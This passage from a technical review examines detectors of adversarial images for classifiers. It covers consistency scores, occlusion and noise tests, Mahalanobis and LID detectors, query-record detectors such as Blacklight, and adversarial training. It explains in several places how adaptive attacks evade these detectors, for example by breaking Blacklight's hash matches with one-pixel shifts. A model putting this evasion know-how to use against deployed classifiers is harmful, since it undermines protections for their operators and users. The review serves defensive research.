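The consistency score took 8 to 15 times as long to compute. Kalita and Singh also checked the redundancy condition more directly by sorting pictures into ten groups by margin. Within these groups, the size of the movement separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of only 0.515. Clean pictures whose predictions flip mostly have small margins, so the margin already identifies them.

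A network's predictions can also be stable but wrong. When Kalita and Singh removed 98% of the bird and cat pictures from the training data, the network recognised those classes only 9% of the time. Its predictions for those classes still survived 82% of the small changes.

The same inequality can replace the repeated runs with a guarantee. The user measures how far the six changes move the logits on a set of ordinary, unlabelled pictures, and sets a cut-off that exceeds √2 times each picture's largest movement for at least 95% of them. The method certifies any new picture whose margin is above the cut-off. The chance that a new picture is certified but one of the six changes flips its prediction is at most 5%. In 84 tests, the method certified 23% of pictures on average, and the networks classified 98.9% of those correctly.

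The guarantee applies only when the new pictures come from the same source as those used to set the cut-off, so it doesn't cover attacks. PGD could even make a wrong answer more likely to be certified, because it creates large margins.

### Noisy pictures

The redundancy condition can fail when noise has inflated the network's confidence. Suppose two noisy pictures produce the same logits, but the network is right about one and wrong about the other because of the noise. Blurring removes some of the noise, so it is more likely to change the wrong prediction than the right one.

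Kalita and Singh found this pattern on CIFAR-10-C. Averaged over all 19 kinds of corruption, the consistency score had a slightly lower AUROC than softmax confidence (0.828 versus 0.835). But on the four kinds of noise, it beat the margin by 0.05 to 0.11, and a score based on blur alone did better still (0.878 versus 0.753 for the margin). On blurred pictures, the consistency score was about 0.04 worse than the margin.

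Adding stability to confidence helped most on the corruptions where confidence was most inflated. Across the 19 corruptions, the rank correlation between overconfidence and the benefit of adding stability was 0.88. Both were largest for noise.

A user who doesn't know what kind of damage to expect would gain much less. Kalita and Singh trained a model to combine stability and confidence, and measured how much stability improved its AUROC under noise:

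| Labelled pictures used to train the combination | Improvement under noise |
|---|---|
| The same kind of noise | 0.13 |
| All other corruptions, including other kinds of noise | 0.067 |
| Only corruptions other than noise | 0.002 |
| Only clean pictures | 0.009 |

Under blur, a combination trained on the other families of corruption did 0.046 worse than confidence alone. The plain consistency score is useful on noisy pictures, where it beat the margin without any training, but it is hard to tell when to rely on it. A separate check for noise might solve this, but Kalita and Singh didn't test one.

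### Stability under attack

An attack also misleads the network's first output, so stability might add information there too. Kalita and Singh first tested PGD attacks that took no account of the consistency score. These are the AUROCs for separating clean CIFAR-10 pictures from attacked ones:

| Score | 2/255 | 4/255 | 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consistency, all six changes | 0.829 | 0.800 | 0.726 |
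| Consistency, noise only | 0.583 | 0.224 | 0.061 |
| Movement of hidden features | 0.914 | 0.936 | 0.888 |

Softmax confidence had an AUROC of at most 0.370 in the same test. The best of these scores measures how far the six changes move the values in the network's second-to-last layer, not whether they alter the final answer.

The consistency score got worse at detecting attacks as the attack budget grew, probably because PGD had pushed the images further past the decision boundary. When the score used only noise, predictions on images from the larger attacks looked more stable than predictions on unattacked images. Noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 seems too weak to undo these attacks.

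Kalita and Singh then gave the attacker knowledge of the score. The adaptive attack tried to maximise

L(x′, y) − λ · (average instability of the current answer)

The first part is the usual loss for the true class y. The instability is high when the six changed copies disagree with the network's current answer for x′, or when their confidence differs. A larger λ puts more weight on stability. They ran the attack for 20 steps on four networks:

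| Budget | Weight λ | Attacks that changed the label | Detection AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4/255 | 0 | 98% | 0.81 |
| 4/255 | 1 | 70% | 0.67 |
| 4/255 | 5 | 6% | 0.09 |
| 8/255 | 0 | 100% | 0.76 |
| 8/255 | 1 | 86% | 0.67 |
| 8/255 | 5 | 9% | 0.05 |

At 4/255 with a weight of 5, 94% of the attacked pictures kept their label, and accepting a picture whose label hasn't changed does little harm. The AUROC of 0.09 therefore overstates the harm by making the attack look like a complete evasion of the detector.

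The AUROC is an average over all the attacked pictures, so the few successful attacks hardly affect it. Even if the detector had ranked every successful attack as less stable than every clean picture, those attacks would have contributed only 0.06 to the AUROC. The AUROC is therefore almost no evidence of whether successful attacks went undetected. Measuring that would require counting the pictures that both fooled the network and passed a fixed threshold.

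The results for a weight of 1 are more informative, because 70% of those attacks changed the label. But the AUROC of 0.67 includes the 30% that failed. If the detector could not tell the failed attacks from clean pictures, giving an AUROC of 0.5, the AUROC for the successful ones would be about 0.74. If the failed attacks were as stable as the pictures attacked with a weight of 5, it would be about 0.92. The detector may therefore have worked better on successful attacks than the table suggests.

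Kalita and Singh conclude that, with this objective, an attacker can fool the network or stay stable but can rarely do both. The objective itself may explain much of this, including why so few labels changed. When the attack starts, the network's answer is usually right, so the stability term rewards the attack for keeping that answer on the six copies. Because the copies are nearly identical to the picture and the stability term has a weight of 5, the attack pushes much harder towards the right class than away from it.

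An attacker could avoid this conflict by choosing a wrong class at the start and making the picture and all six copies favour it, or by fooling the network first and improving stability afterwards. Kalita and Singh tried neither approach, but they acknowledge that stronger attacks might remove the trade-off and don't claim that the detector is robust.

### Covering part of the picture

Li, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Learning Models Are Vulnerable, but Adversarial Examples Are Even More Vulnerable*, tested whether attacked pictures are sensitive to having a small part covered. Their detector slides a dark square over a CIFAR-10 picture and classifies the picture at each position. It then averages the entropy of the class probabilities across all positions and flags the picture if the average is above a threshold.

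The detector is closer to a confidence threshold averaged over many partly covered copies of a picture than to the measure of instability they describe, because it doesn't compare the network's answers across copies. If the network labels half the copies "truck" and the rest "frog", each with full confidence, every entropy is zero and the picture counts as perfectly stable. A picture that gets a low-confidence answer on every copy scores high even if the label never changes.

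Its results fit that description. The table covers a ResNet-18 with 96% accuracy and a 7-by-7-pixel square. The share of clean pictures flagged is calculated from the precision and recall that Li and colleagues report.

| Attack | Attacks caught | Clean pictures flagged | Accuracy of the detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| JSMA, which changes only a few pixels | 97% | 5% | 96.0% |
| DeepFool | 95% | 15% | 90.0% |
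| One-step gradient sign | 93% | 22% | 85.5% |
| PGD | 75% | 23% | 76.0% |
| Repeated gradient sign | 81% | 56% | 62.5% |

Half the pictures in each test were attacked, so guessing would give an accuracy of 50%. The detector caught nearly all of the DeepFool attacks, which stop near the model's decision boundary, where confidence is low. It did much worse against the two repeated gradient attacks, which usually raise confidence. It caught 81% of the repeated gradient sign attacks, but at that setting it also flagged more than half of the clean pictures.

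Even these figures are optimistic, because Li and colleagues tried several thresholds for each attack and reported the best result. In practice, a defender has to choose one threshold without knowing which attack to expect.

The paper also compares the detector's 76% accuracy against PGD with about 47% for adversarially trained networks, but these figures are for different tasks. The 47% is the share of attacked pictures that a network still classifies correctly, and it doesn't account for clean pictures that the detector wrongly flags.

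None of the attacks was designed to evade the detector, although such an attack would be simple to build. Covering part of a picture leaves a usable gradient for the rest, so an attacker could search for a picture that the network confidently assigns to the wrong class wherever the square is placed.

### Adding noise to medical scans

Noise tests have since been used again in medical imaging. *Robust Detection of Directional Adversarial Attacks in Deep Neural Networks* (Malatyński and Jaworek-Korjakowska, 2026) evaluates one on chest X-rays, brain scans and retinal photographs. The networks classify each image as healthy or diseased, and an attacker might want a diseased scan to pass as healthy.

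The detector adds Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.03 to a scan and measures how far the network's output moves. It repeats this eight times and takes the median. It flags the scan if this median is more than twice the standard deviation of the movements seen on clean scans. Across four attacks, three networks and three collections of scans, it caught 94.8% of attacks on average and flagged 3.0% of clean scans.

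The way the attacks ran made them easy to detect. Each iterative attack stopped as soon as the network's answer changed, including PGD, which normally keeps going. The wrong answer therefore scored only slightly higher than the original one, and a little noise could reverse the change. The noise was also large compared with the attacks, most of which changed each brightness value by no more than 0.01.

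An attacker who let PGD continue might do much better. Kalita and Singh ran PGD for a fixed number of steps, and the noise-only score ranked most pictures attacked at 4/255 as more stable than clean ones. They used weaker noise and different networks, so the result may not carry over to scans with noise of 0.03.

The main results also leave out scans that the network got wrong before any attack and attacks that failed to change its answer. A separate test on chest X-rays included both, and the detector caught 86.1% of attacks and flagged 3.0% of clean scans. Some of the attacks it missed were harmless because they hadn't changed the network's answer.

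Malatyński and Jaworek-Korjakowska didn't test an attack designed to evade their detector. They argue that noise destroys the information an attack depends on, and cite "the inability to craft an adaptive attack" as one of the method's strengths. But averaging over noise is a standard way to make an attack survive it, and Tramèr and colleagues used it in 2020 to reduce a similar detector's success to zero. A network with only two classes may be even easier to attack this way, because the attacker has one output to control.

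## Detectors that use hidden features, known attacks or query records

Some detectors look beyond the classifier's output for signs of attack, such as odd pixel patterns, unusual values in the network's inner layers, or a run of nearly identical pictures from one user. These signs can reveal attacks that leave confidence high. But the network computes its inner values from a picture the attacker controls, so an attacker who knows how the detector works can try to make those values look normal too.

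### Ten detectors from 2016 and 2017

Carlini and Wagner took their ten detectors from seven papers and tested them mainly on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and on CIFAR-10. They attacked each classifier with their own method, first ignoring the detector and then targeting it, and judged a detector largely by how much more an attacker had to change an image. Fooling an undefended digit classifier took an average Euclidean change of 2.05.

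Three of the detectors use a network trained to recognise attacked pictures. One adds an extra class to the classifier for attacked pictures, another uses a separate network, and a third attaches a small network to the classifier's inner layers. Against attackers who ignored the detector, the extra class caught 98.5% of attacks on MNIST and the separate network 98%. Both did much worse on the photographs in CIFAR-10, where they had to flag 40% of clean pictures to catch 70% of attacks. The inner-layer detector, which its designers built for CIFAR-10, caught 99% of simple attacks such as the fast gradient sign method. It caught only 81% of Carlini-Wagner attacks and flagged 28% of clean pictures.

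All three failed once the attacker targeted them. For the first two, the average change to the image rose by only about 10% on digits and by less than 5% on CIFAR-10. For the inner-layer detector, it rose from 0.169 to 0.227, but the change was still too small to see. Carlini and Wagner ranked detection by a second neural network as the least effective idea, since that network can be fooled in the same way as the classifier.

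Three other detectors use principal component analysis, which describes each picture as a mixture of fixed patterns, ordered by how much the training pictures vary along them. Hendrycks and Gimpel had noticed that the last patterns, which hardly matter in ordinary pictures, contribute more to attacked ones. Carlini and Wagner traced this to the border around MNIST digits, which is almost always black. The last 74 of the 784 patterns therefore describe mostly border pixels, which standard attacks brighten slightly. On CIFAR-10, which has no such border, they found no detectable difference in the last patterns. Even on MNIST, an attacker can avoid changing those patterns.

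A related defence gives the classifier only the first few patterns. With 25 patterns, a simple network was nearly three times as hard to attack as with all 784. However, almost any undefended convolutional network, the standard design for images, was harder to attack than this defended network. When Carlini and Wagner applied the same defence to a convolutional network, it did not make the network any harder to attack.

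The last detector in this group runs a series of tests on the values in the classifier's inner layers and flags any picture that fails at least one. On CIFAR-10, the first test caught 56% of attacks but also flagged 40% of clean pictures. The whole series is useless because it flagged 98% of clean pictures.

Two detectors compare pictures statistically with clean ones. One compares whole sets of pictures using a measure called maximum mean discrepancy. It could not tell a set of 100 attacked digits from clean ones, and on CIFAR-10 it failed even with 10,000 attacked pictures. The other, kernel density estimation, scores a single picture by how close its values in the last hidden layer are to those of training pictures from the predicted class:

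density(x) = (1/n) · Σ exp(−‖h(x) − h(s)‖² / σ²)

Here h gives the hidden values, s runs over the n training pictures of that class, and σ sets how quickly the score falls with distance. The detector worked on digits against attackers who ignored it. On CIFAR-10, the attacked picture had a higher density than its original 80% of the time, so a detector that flags low density would usually have flagged the original instead. The two-phase attack described earlier also defeated the detector on digits, although the average change rose to 3.81, enough for a person to start noticing. The attacker needed only 100 training pictures to imitate the score.

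The detector that randomly switches off parts of the network, a technique called dropout, runs each picture through about 30 of these thinned networks and measures how much their class probabilities vary:

U(x) = average of ‖p‖² − ‖average of p‖²

If every run gives the same probabilities, U is zero. If half the runs give (1, 0) and the other half give (0, 1), the first term is 1 and the second is 0.5, so U is 0.5. Carlini and Wagner used a threshold of 0.02 on digits. The detector caught 75% of their standard attacks on digits and, unusually, more on CIFAR-10 (95%).

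The attack described earlier, which fools many thinned networks at once, nearly always got past this detector, but it needed larger changes than most of the other detectors required. The average change rose from 2.05 to 3.68 on digits and about fivefold on CIFAR-10, to 1.1. A picture that fools many thinned networks also tends to fool networks the attacker has never seen, and such pictures always require larger changes. Carlini and Wagner considered this the only one of the ten detectors that they had not completely broken. The average change on CIFAR-10 was more than twice the Euclidean limit of 0.5 that later became standard, so this attack would probably have failed on many pictures within that limit. But the attack aimed for a specific wrong class each time, which is harder than reaching any wrong class, and newer attacks might need smaller changes.

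The tenth detector blurs the picture by replacing each pixel with the average of a 3-by-3 block. This undid 80% of the low-confidence attacks on digits. An attacker who knows about the blur can treat it as one more layer of the network. When Carlini and Wagner did this, the average change their attack made to the picture didn't increase.

Six of the ten detectors did much worse than their designers believed, even against attacks that weren't designed to evade them. When the attacker had full knowledge of the detector, five added no robustness, three added a little, and two helped only on simple pictures. That count seems to depend on whether a person could see the change to the picture, since dropout did make CIFAR-10 pictures considerably harder to attack.

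### Mahalanobis distance

Later detectors measured more carefully how far a picture's hidden features are from those of the training data. *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks* (2018) used the Mahalanobis distance, which takes into account how much each feature normally varies. The detector computes the average features μ_c of each class c, and a matrix Σ that records how much the features vary and how they vary together. The score is the squared distance to the nearest class:

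M(x) = min over c of (h(x) − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h(x) − μ_c)

Suppose two unrelated features have typical spreads of 0.1 and 2. If a picture differs from the class average by 1 in each, the first feature adds (1/0.1)² = 100 to its squared distance from the average, and the second adds (1/2)² = 0.25. Ordinary distance would count the two differences equally. *Provable Adversarial Detection* (2026) explains that the method relies on attacks pushing a picture away from the region where natural pictures lie.

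Against attackers who ignore it, the detector works fairly well. *Why is the Mahalanobis Distance Effective for Anomaly Detection?* (2020) compared it with a detector based on local intrinsic dimensionality, a measure of how a picture's neighbours are spaced. Both detectors learn from examples of attacks, so the comparison includes attacks that the training left out. These are the AUROCs for a DenseNet, a common convolutional design, on CIFAR-10:

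| Attack | Mahalanobis, attack in training | Mahalanobis, attack not in training | Dimensionality, attack in training | Dimensionality, attack not in training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated gradient sign | 0.998 | 0.995 | 0.997 | 0.940 |
| DeepFool | 0.834 | 0.832 | 0.850 | 0.704 |
| Carlini-Wagner | 0.849 | 0.857 | 0.803 | 0.688 |

Both detectors did best against the repeated gradient attack, which usually drives confidence up, and worse against the two attacks that normally stop near the decision boundary. A confidence threshold shows the opposite pattern, so combining it with one of these detectors should catch more attacks, as long as the attacker doesn't adapt to either method.

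The 2018 paper considered an attacker with access to the detector. It generated "garbage images" by minimising the distance to a chosen class and checked whether several detectors would flag them. This left open the main question of whether an attacker could alter a photograph within a small budget to fool the classifier and the detector together, as a real attacker would. The paper also argued that such an attacker would need to know something about the training data to compute the averages and Σ.

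*Learning to Verify* ran the missing test in November 2026, using an attack designed to evade the detector as well as fool the classifier. It tested a simpler version of the detector that ignores how features vary together. With a budget of 8/255, the attack evaded the detector on 100% of the CIFAR-10 pictures that fooled the classifier, and on 97% and 99.7% in two other datasets. The AUROC on CIFAR-10 was 0.006, meaning the detector almost always rated attacked pictures as more typical than clean ones. When Kalita and Singh used PGD that ignored the detector, the Mahalanobis score reached an AUROC of 0.875 at the same budget. The two studies used different networks and versions of the score, but those differences are hardly enough to explain such a large gap.

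A very different kind of attack evaded the Mahalanobis distance just as easily. In *A New Kind of Adversarial Example*, Borji (2026) changed pictures so heavily that people would struggle to recognise them, while the classifier kept its original label with a confidence near 1. At a false positive rate of 5%, confidence and energy scores flagged none of these pictures, and the Mahalanobis detector flagged all of them. Once the attack also targeted the detector, it evaded detection and still fooled the classifier just as often.

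### Local intrinsic dimensionality

*Characterizing Adversarial Subspaces Using Local Intrinsic Dimensionality* (2018) looked at how a picture's nearest neighbours are spaced. On a flat sheet, doubling the radius around a point takes in about four times as many neighbours, and in ordinary space it takes in eight times as many. The faster the number grows, the more dimensions the data seem to have around that point. If rᵢ is the distance to the i-th nearest of k neighbours, the usual estimate is

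LID = −1 / [(1/k) · Σ ln(rᵢ / r_k)]

With four neighbours at distances 1, 2, 3 and 4, the estimate is 1.7. With neighbours at 3.4, 3.7, 3.9 and 4, it is 15, because the nearest is almost as far away as the fourth. The paper found higher estimates for attacked pictures than for clean ones. It measured the distances in several layers of the network and trained a simple classifier on the results.

The paper reported that the detector withstood low-confidence Carlini-Wagner attacks, including a version that tried to reduce the estimate and never succeeded. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) explains that failure. The gradient shows how to change the distances to the picture's current neighbours, but as the attack alters the picture, other training pictures become its neighbours. The gradient therefore guided the attack poorly, and the attack's failure was only weak evidence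 that the detector was robust.

*Obfuscated Gradients* got much better results with a simpler attack that left the detector out of the search and only increased confidence in the wrong class. With a perturbation limit of 0.015, or about 4/255, this attack cut the classifier's accuracy to 2%. The detector accepted 97% of the attacked pictures and 98% of the clean ones, so it barely distinguished between them.

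Lu and Chen (2018), in *On the Limitation of Local Intrinsic Dimensionality*, found the same weakness on digits and CIFAR-10 soon afterwards. The detector's performance depended heavily on the attack's confidence setting κ, and training it on attacks with a mixture of settings gave surprisingly poor results. The detector also failed on pictures that the attacker had designed using a different network. High dimensionality around a picture therefore seems to be a trace of only certain attacks at certain settings.

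### Four detectors broken in 2021

The four published detectors that Bryniarski and colleagues attacked in 2021 rely on quite different signals.

In the honeypot defence, the defender trains the network to respond strongly to a few small, secret patterns, each made of five 3-by-3 squares on CIFAR-10. An attack that follows the gradient should then drift towards one of these patterns, because they offer an easy way to change the network's answer. The detector flags any picture that produces internal values similar to those of a planted pattern. It works well against naive attackers, with an AUROC of 0.994 for the one-step gradient sign method.

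Dense-layer analysis trains a second network on the values that clean and attacked pictures produce in the classifier's fully connected layers. The sensitivity inconsistency detector runs a second classifier alongside the original. This second classifier first applies a wavelet transform, which splits the picture into coarse and fine detail. The detector flags a picture if the two classifiers disagree too much, on the theory that attacked pictures lie near sharply curved parts of the decision boundary.

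Steganalysis is the study of how to find messages hidden in pictures. The detector based on it uses the differences between neighbouring pixels and doesn't use the classifier. It counts how often one difference follows another along eight directions, because small attacks disturb the regular pattern of natural pictures.

The table shows, for each detector, how often an attack with a budget of 0.01 produced a chosen wrong class without being detected. Each rate is for the more successful of the two attacks that Bryniarski and colleagues designed to avoid wasting the budget.

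| Detector | Success in the original evaluation | Success, 5% of clean pictures flagged | Success, 50% of clean pictures flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honeypot | 2% | 100% | 93% |
| Dense-layer analysis | at most 13% | 83% | 44% |
| Sensitivity inconsistency | at most 9% | 93% | 77% |
| Steganalysis | 3% | 99% | 54% |

A honeypot's planted pattern attracts attackers only if they follow the classifier's gradient without checking the detector. An attacker who can compute the detector's score learns which internal values to avoid and can still fool the classifier in other ways.

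The evidence is strong for the first three detectors, because Bryniarski and colleagues used the designers' own code and trained models. The designers of the honeypot and dense-layer defences also confirmed that the attacked pictures evaded their detectors. The evidence is weaker for the steganalysis detector, which Bryniarski and colleagues rebuilt. They replaced its final stage with a small neural network and tested only the simpler of its two sets of pixel statistics. They expected the richer set to add little, but didn't check.

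### Watching a user's queries

The detectors above examine one picture at a time. A company that offers a classifier online can also look at the pictures it has already received. An attacker without the network's weights often has to submit tens of thousands of slightly different versions of one picture to find the decision boundary, which ordinary users seldom do.

Lee, Fang and Chang (2026), in *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks*, describe how detectors that use query records developed. In 2020, Chen, Carlini and Wagner proposed comparing each new picture with earlier ones from the same account. An attacker could avoid this check by opening several accounts. Blacklight, from 2022, compares pictures across all accounts. It rounds brightness values to coarse steps, divides them into short windows and stores a hash (a short code) for some of the windows. Two nearly identical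 pictures share many hashes, so Blacklight flags the second one.

An attacker can break these matches without changing the picture much. Lee and colleagues moved one pixel in every window up or down by a full rounding step, which changes the window's hash. They added this to an existing attack and evaded Blacklight at its recommended settings. *Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations* (2026) used a similar idea, randomising its queries, and Blacklight detected none of its attacks on ImageNet.

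OARS, a more general method, submits noisy copies of a picture to find how much random noise makes the detector treat two queries as different. It then builds that much noise into an existing attack.

In June 2026, Lee and colleagues proposed a detector meant to withstand this. Its first stage uses coarser rounding than Blacklight, with steps of 80 brightness levels instead of 50, and adds secret randomness to the rounding. Coarser rounding makes more pictures look alike, which produces more false alarms. A second stage tests whether the classifier's probability for the first picture's class follows a trend across a series of at least 15 similar pictures. An attack usually pushes that probability steadily in one direction, whereas it fluctuates at random across stills from a fixed camera.

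The second stage fixes a serious fault in Blacklight, which often flags harmless series of similar images as attacks. When Lee and colleagues gave Blacklight 100 series of camera stills, it flagged all of them in the CIFAR-10 test and 96 in the ImageNet test. It also flagged most series of noisy copies of one picture. The new detector flagged none of these harmless series and caught all 100 series from real attacks. However, a scene that slowly darkens or fogs over might also make the probability drift, and the test doesn't seem to have included one.

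Lee and colleagues tested the first stage by combining OARS with two attacks that use only the classifier's answers, HopSkipJump and the Boundary Attack. Each attack had 50,000 queries per picture. The noise is given in brightness levels out of 255, and the Boundary Attack figures are standard deviations.

| Pictures | Attack | Noise chosen, Blacklight | Noise chosen, new detector | Success, Blacklight | Success, new detector |
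|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | HopSkipJump | ±6.5 | ±13.7 | 0% | 0% |
| CIFAR-10 | Boundary Attack | 4.0 | 8.1 | 0% | 0% |
| ImageNet | HopSkipJump | ±8.1 | ±17.9 | 35% | 0% |
| ImageNet | Boundary Attack | 4.7 | 8.8 | 55% | 0% |

Lee and colleagues conclude that evading the new detector takes so much noise that the attack defeats its own purpose. Noise of ±17.9 levels is more than twice the usual budget of 8/255 and probably visible. But only the queries need this noise, and they don't have to deceive anyone. The noise protects the classifier only by making its answers less useful for finding the boundary. A more patient attacker could average over more queries, and Lee and colleagues acknowledge that an attack could still succeed after more than 50,000 queries.

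The test also used only 20 pictures from each collection, and no successes in 20 attempts is compatible with a true success rate of up to about 14%. On CIFAR-10 the attack failed against Blacklight too, so only the ImageNet results show an improvement. Lee and colleagues do not report testing their own one-pixel trick adjusted to the new rounding steps, or an attack that hides the trend from the second stage. Nobody outside the team appears to have tried either.

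Detectors that rely on query records can't stop an attacker who needs only a few queries. Someone with the model's weights, or with a similar network to practise on, can prepare the attack without querying the target model and then submit a single image.

### Three proposals from 2026

Three more detectors from 2026 learn from known attacks or use hidden features. Only their designers appear to have tested them, and the attackers in those tests differed greatly.

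*AEGIS* (Boughdiri, Msahli and Bifet, 2026) had the easiest test. Its detector has a network that learns to recognise five types of attack, including PGD and stickers that cover part of the picture. The detector also makes ten altered copies of each picture and measures how much the labels and hidden features change. A final classifier turns these measurements into a decision and an estimate of its own uncertainty. On Tiny ImageNet, a smaller version of ImageNet with 200 classes, the AUROC was about 0.92. It was between 0.84 and 0.87 for attacks left out of training.

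All of these attacks targeted the classifier without accounting for the detector, so in Carlini and Wagner's terms the attacker had zero knowledge of it. The results therefore resemble the early successes of detectors that later failed. Boughdiri and colleagues compare AEGIS with its rivals only by listing which features each one has, without running them on the same pictures. They are also unclear about how the final classifier was trained, because they report using only clean pictures even though it is supposed to distinguish five types of attack.

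*Learning to Verify* used a much stronger test, in which the attacker targeted the detector directly. Its detector is a second network, the verifier, that starts as a copy of the classifier and then trains on attacks that fool the classifier and are designed to fool the verifier too. The classifier picks a class for each picture, and the detector flags the picture if the verifier gives that class too low a probability. The table shows the share of successful attacks that each detector accepted, with thresholds that flagged about 5% of clean pictures. STL-10 is another collection of labelled photographs. The other detectors use softmax confidence, energy, Mahalanobis distance or a simple classifier trained on hidden values.

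| Pictures | Four other detectors, 8/255 | Verifier, 8/255 | Verifier, Euclidean distance 3.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 98–100% | 57% | 96% |
| SVHN | 97–99% | 57% | 95% |
| STL-10 | 100% | 51% | 38% |

The verifier did far better than the others, but it still accepted more than half of the attacks within the usual maximum-change budget. The Euclidean results may understate the protection in practice, because they used a distance of 3.0, six times the usual CIFAR-10 budget of 0.5. They show that the protection has limits, but they don't measure how it performs at 0.5.

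A signature, in the "signature-guided training" of the paper's subtitle, is a set of hidden values that best separates genuine members of a class from attacked pictures that pass as members. The training used signatures to produce attacks that look more natural inside the network. However, a verifier trained without them accepted fewer attacks on CIFAR-10, 51% instead of 57%. The signatures mainly helped the verifier classify clean pictures correctly. When the training left out attacks, the detector accepted 99.8% of them. So nearly all the protection came from training the verifier on attacks aimed at it, and little or none from the hidden features.

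This result casts doubt on *GraphRectify* (Vashagh and Razavi-Far, 2026), which the same two researchers proposed a month earlier. A detector that uses a classifier's hidden features stops working when the company replaces the classifier, because the new network arranges its features differently. *GraphRectify* takes features from four stages of the network, treats them as linked points in a graph, and trains a detector on how they relate. For a new classifier, it keeps the detector and learns only a small correction to the new features, using the old network as a reference. It therefore has to run both networks on every picture.

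The transferred detector had an average AUROC of 0.877 across three image datasets and four attacks, compared with 0.840 for a detector trained from scratch on the new classifier. With only 1% of the training data, the detector trained from scratch did better. At a fixed threshold, the transferred detector was right 70.8% of the time.

The attacks did take the detector into account, and they cut the classifier's accuracy to 9%. But they always gave the two goals equal weight when adding them together, which is how earlier attacks wasted their budget. Another warning sign is that the one-step attack lowered the AUROC to 0.836, while a 100-step attack lowered it only to 0.912. Some of the one-step attacks may have left the label unchanged, which would make them harder to detect, but a good 100-step attack should still do at least as well.

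*GraphRectify* also trains its detector only on attacks aimed at the classifier. In *Learning to Verify*, the simple classifier trained on hidden values accepted at least 98% of attacks aimed at it. The graph detector is more complex and might resist such attacks better, but attacks with several different weights, or the orthogonal attack from 2021, would probably evade it much more often than in the published tests.

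## Training a model so that its confidence falls under attack

Almost all the networks described so far that gave confident wrong answers were trained only on ordinary pictures. Ordinary training rewards confident correct answers and includes no attacked pictures, so a network does not learn to be less confident on them. The problem may therefore be the training rather than confidence as a signal. If a network could learn to lower its confidence on any input an attacker can produce, a simple confidence threshold might be enough to detect attacks.

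### Adversarial training

Adversarial training, in the form that Mądry and colleagues made standard, trains the network on the worst version of each picture that an attack can find:

minimise, over the network's weights, the average of max L(x + δ, y) over all changes δ within the budget

Trainers usually use PGD to approximate the inner maximum. For each batch of pictures, they attack the current network, then adjust its weights so that it labels the attacked pictures correctly. They then attack the adjusted network with the next batch. A common variant attacks only half of each batch, which keeps more accuracy on clean pictures but usually gives less robustness.

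The aim is to get right answers under attack, but Wu, Jang and colleagues (2018), in *Reinforcing Adversarial Robustness using Model Confidence Induced by Adversarial Training*, showed that the method should also limit confident mistakes. Suppose the average worst-case loss is ρ. If some allowed change gives a wrong class a probability of at least p, the right class has at most 1 − p, so the loss there is at least −ln(1 − p). An average of ρ leaves room for only so many losses of that size. The share of pictures with such a change is therefore at most

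ρ / (−ln(1 − p))

If ρ is 0.5, an attacker can make the model give a wrong answer with a confidence of 0.99 on at most 11% of pictures, 0.9 on at most 22%, and 0.5 on at most 72%. Training may therefore rule out most high-confidence mistakes but leave many low-confidence ones, which a confidence threshold can catch.

Wu and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10 with a network that Mądry and colleagues had trained against changes of up to about 8/255. They took the threshold into account by using an attack that searched for the most confident wrong answer. The table shows how many correctly classified pictures the attack turned into mistakes confident enough to pass the threshold.

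| Training | Budget | No threshold | Threshold 0.90 | Threshold 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial | 0.010 | 11% | 2.2% | 0.0% |
| Adversarial | 0.015 | 14% | 5.4% | 0.3% |
| Adversarial | 0.020 | 21.7% | 14.7% | 3.8% |
| Adversarial | 0.030 | 34.7% | 29.7% | 16.0% |
| Ordinary | 0.010 | 99.3% | 99.1% | 98.9% |

At a budget of 0.010, or about 2.5/255, the 0.90 threshold stopped four in five successful attacks on the adversarially trained network but almost none on the ordinary one. That is a good result for a simple detector that the attacker knows about. At 0.030, close to the usual 8/255, it stopped only one in seven. The lower threshold also rejected 10% to 13% of clean pictures that the network had classified correctly, and the higher one rejected about a quarter.

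Another test in the same paper overstates the network's safety. Using a modified Carlini-Wagner attack with a budget of 0.030, Wu and colleagues found a wrong answer with a confidence of at least 0.9 for 26 of 300 random pictures, compared with 277 for an ordinary network. They concluded, with 90% statistical confidence, that at most 19% of pictures have such an answer within that budget. But the PGD attack in the table found one for 29.7% of correctly classified pictures, or about 26% of all pictures. The 19% limit applies only to the success rate of the modified Carlini-Wagner attack, which is weaker than PGD here.

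### Seventy-one networks under two attacks

Grabinski and colleagues found a similar difference across their 71 adversarially trained networks. Under PGD, the ordinary networks tended to be more confident in their wrong answers than in their right ones, while the adversarially trained networks mostly showed the reverse. A threshold on the adversarially trained networks' confidence could separate right answers on clean pictures from wrong answers on attacked ones. However, this PGD attack was designed only to cause mistakes, not to pass a threshold, so the result is weaker evidence about an adaptive attacker than the test by Wu and colleagues.

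The advantage nearly disappeared under Squares, an attack that makes random changes instead of using gradients. Detecting attacks from confidence then worked almost as well on the ordinary networks as on the adversarially trained ones. Grabinski and colleagues conclude that adversarial training overfits to the kind of attack it uses. The ordinary networks may also have done well only because Squares stops as soon as the label flips, when confidence is still low.

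Their calibration figures are harder to use. They report an average calibration error of 0.67 for ordinary networks on clean CIFAR-10 pictures and 0.19 for adversarially trained ones. A network that is highly confident and right about 95% of the time has an expected calibration error close to zero on the usual definition, so 0.67 must measure something else.

### Teaching confidence to fade

Wu and colleagues suspected that adversarial training is too strict at large budgets. It trains the model to give a confident, correct answer everywhere within 8/255 of a picture, a region that also contains a lot of plain noise. They suggested training the model to be confident only close to the picture and to have low confidence farther out.

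Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2019) built a training method on much the same idea in *Confidence-Calibrated Adversarial Training*. They argue that a network cannot sensibly remain highly confident under perturbations larger than those used in training, because a large enough change may move the image into another class, but that it can remain uncertain however large the perturbation. Their method differs from ordinary adversarial training in two ways.

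The first difference is that their attack raises the highest probability of any wrong class, whereas standard PGD lowers the probability of the right class. An attacker needs a high wrong-class probability to pass a confidence threshold.

The second is the answer that the network should learn. For a change δ and K classes, the target probabilities are a mixture of certainty about the right class and a uniform guess:

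target = λ · (1 for the right class, 0 for the others) + (1 − λ) · 1/K

λ = (1 − min(1, ‖δ‖∞/ε))^ρ

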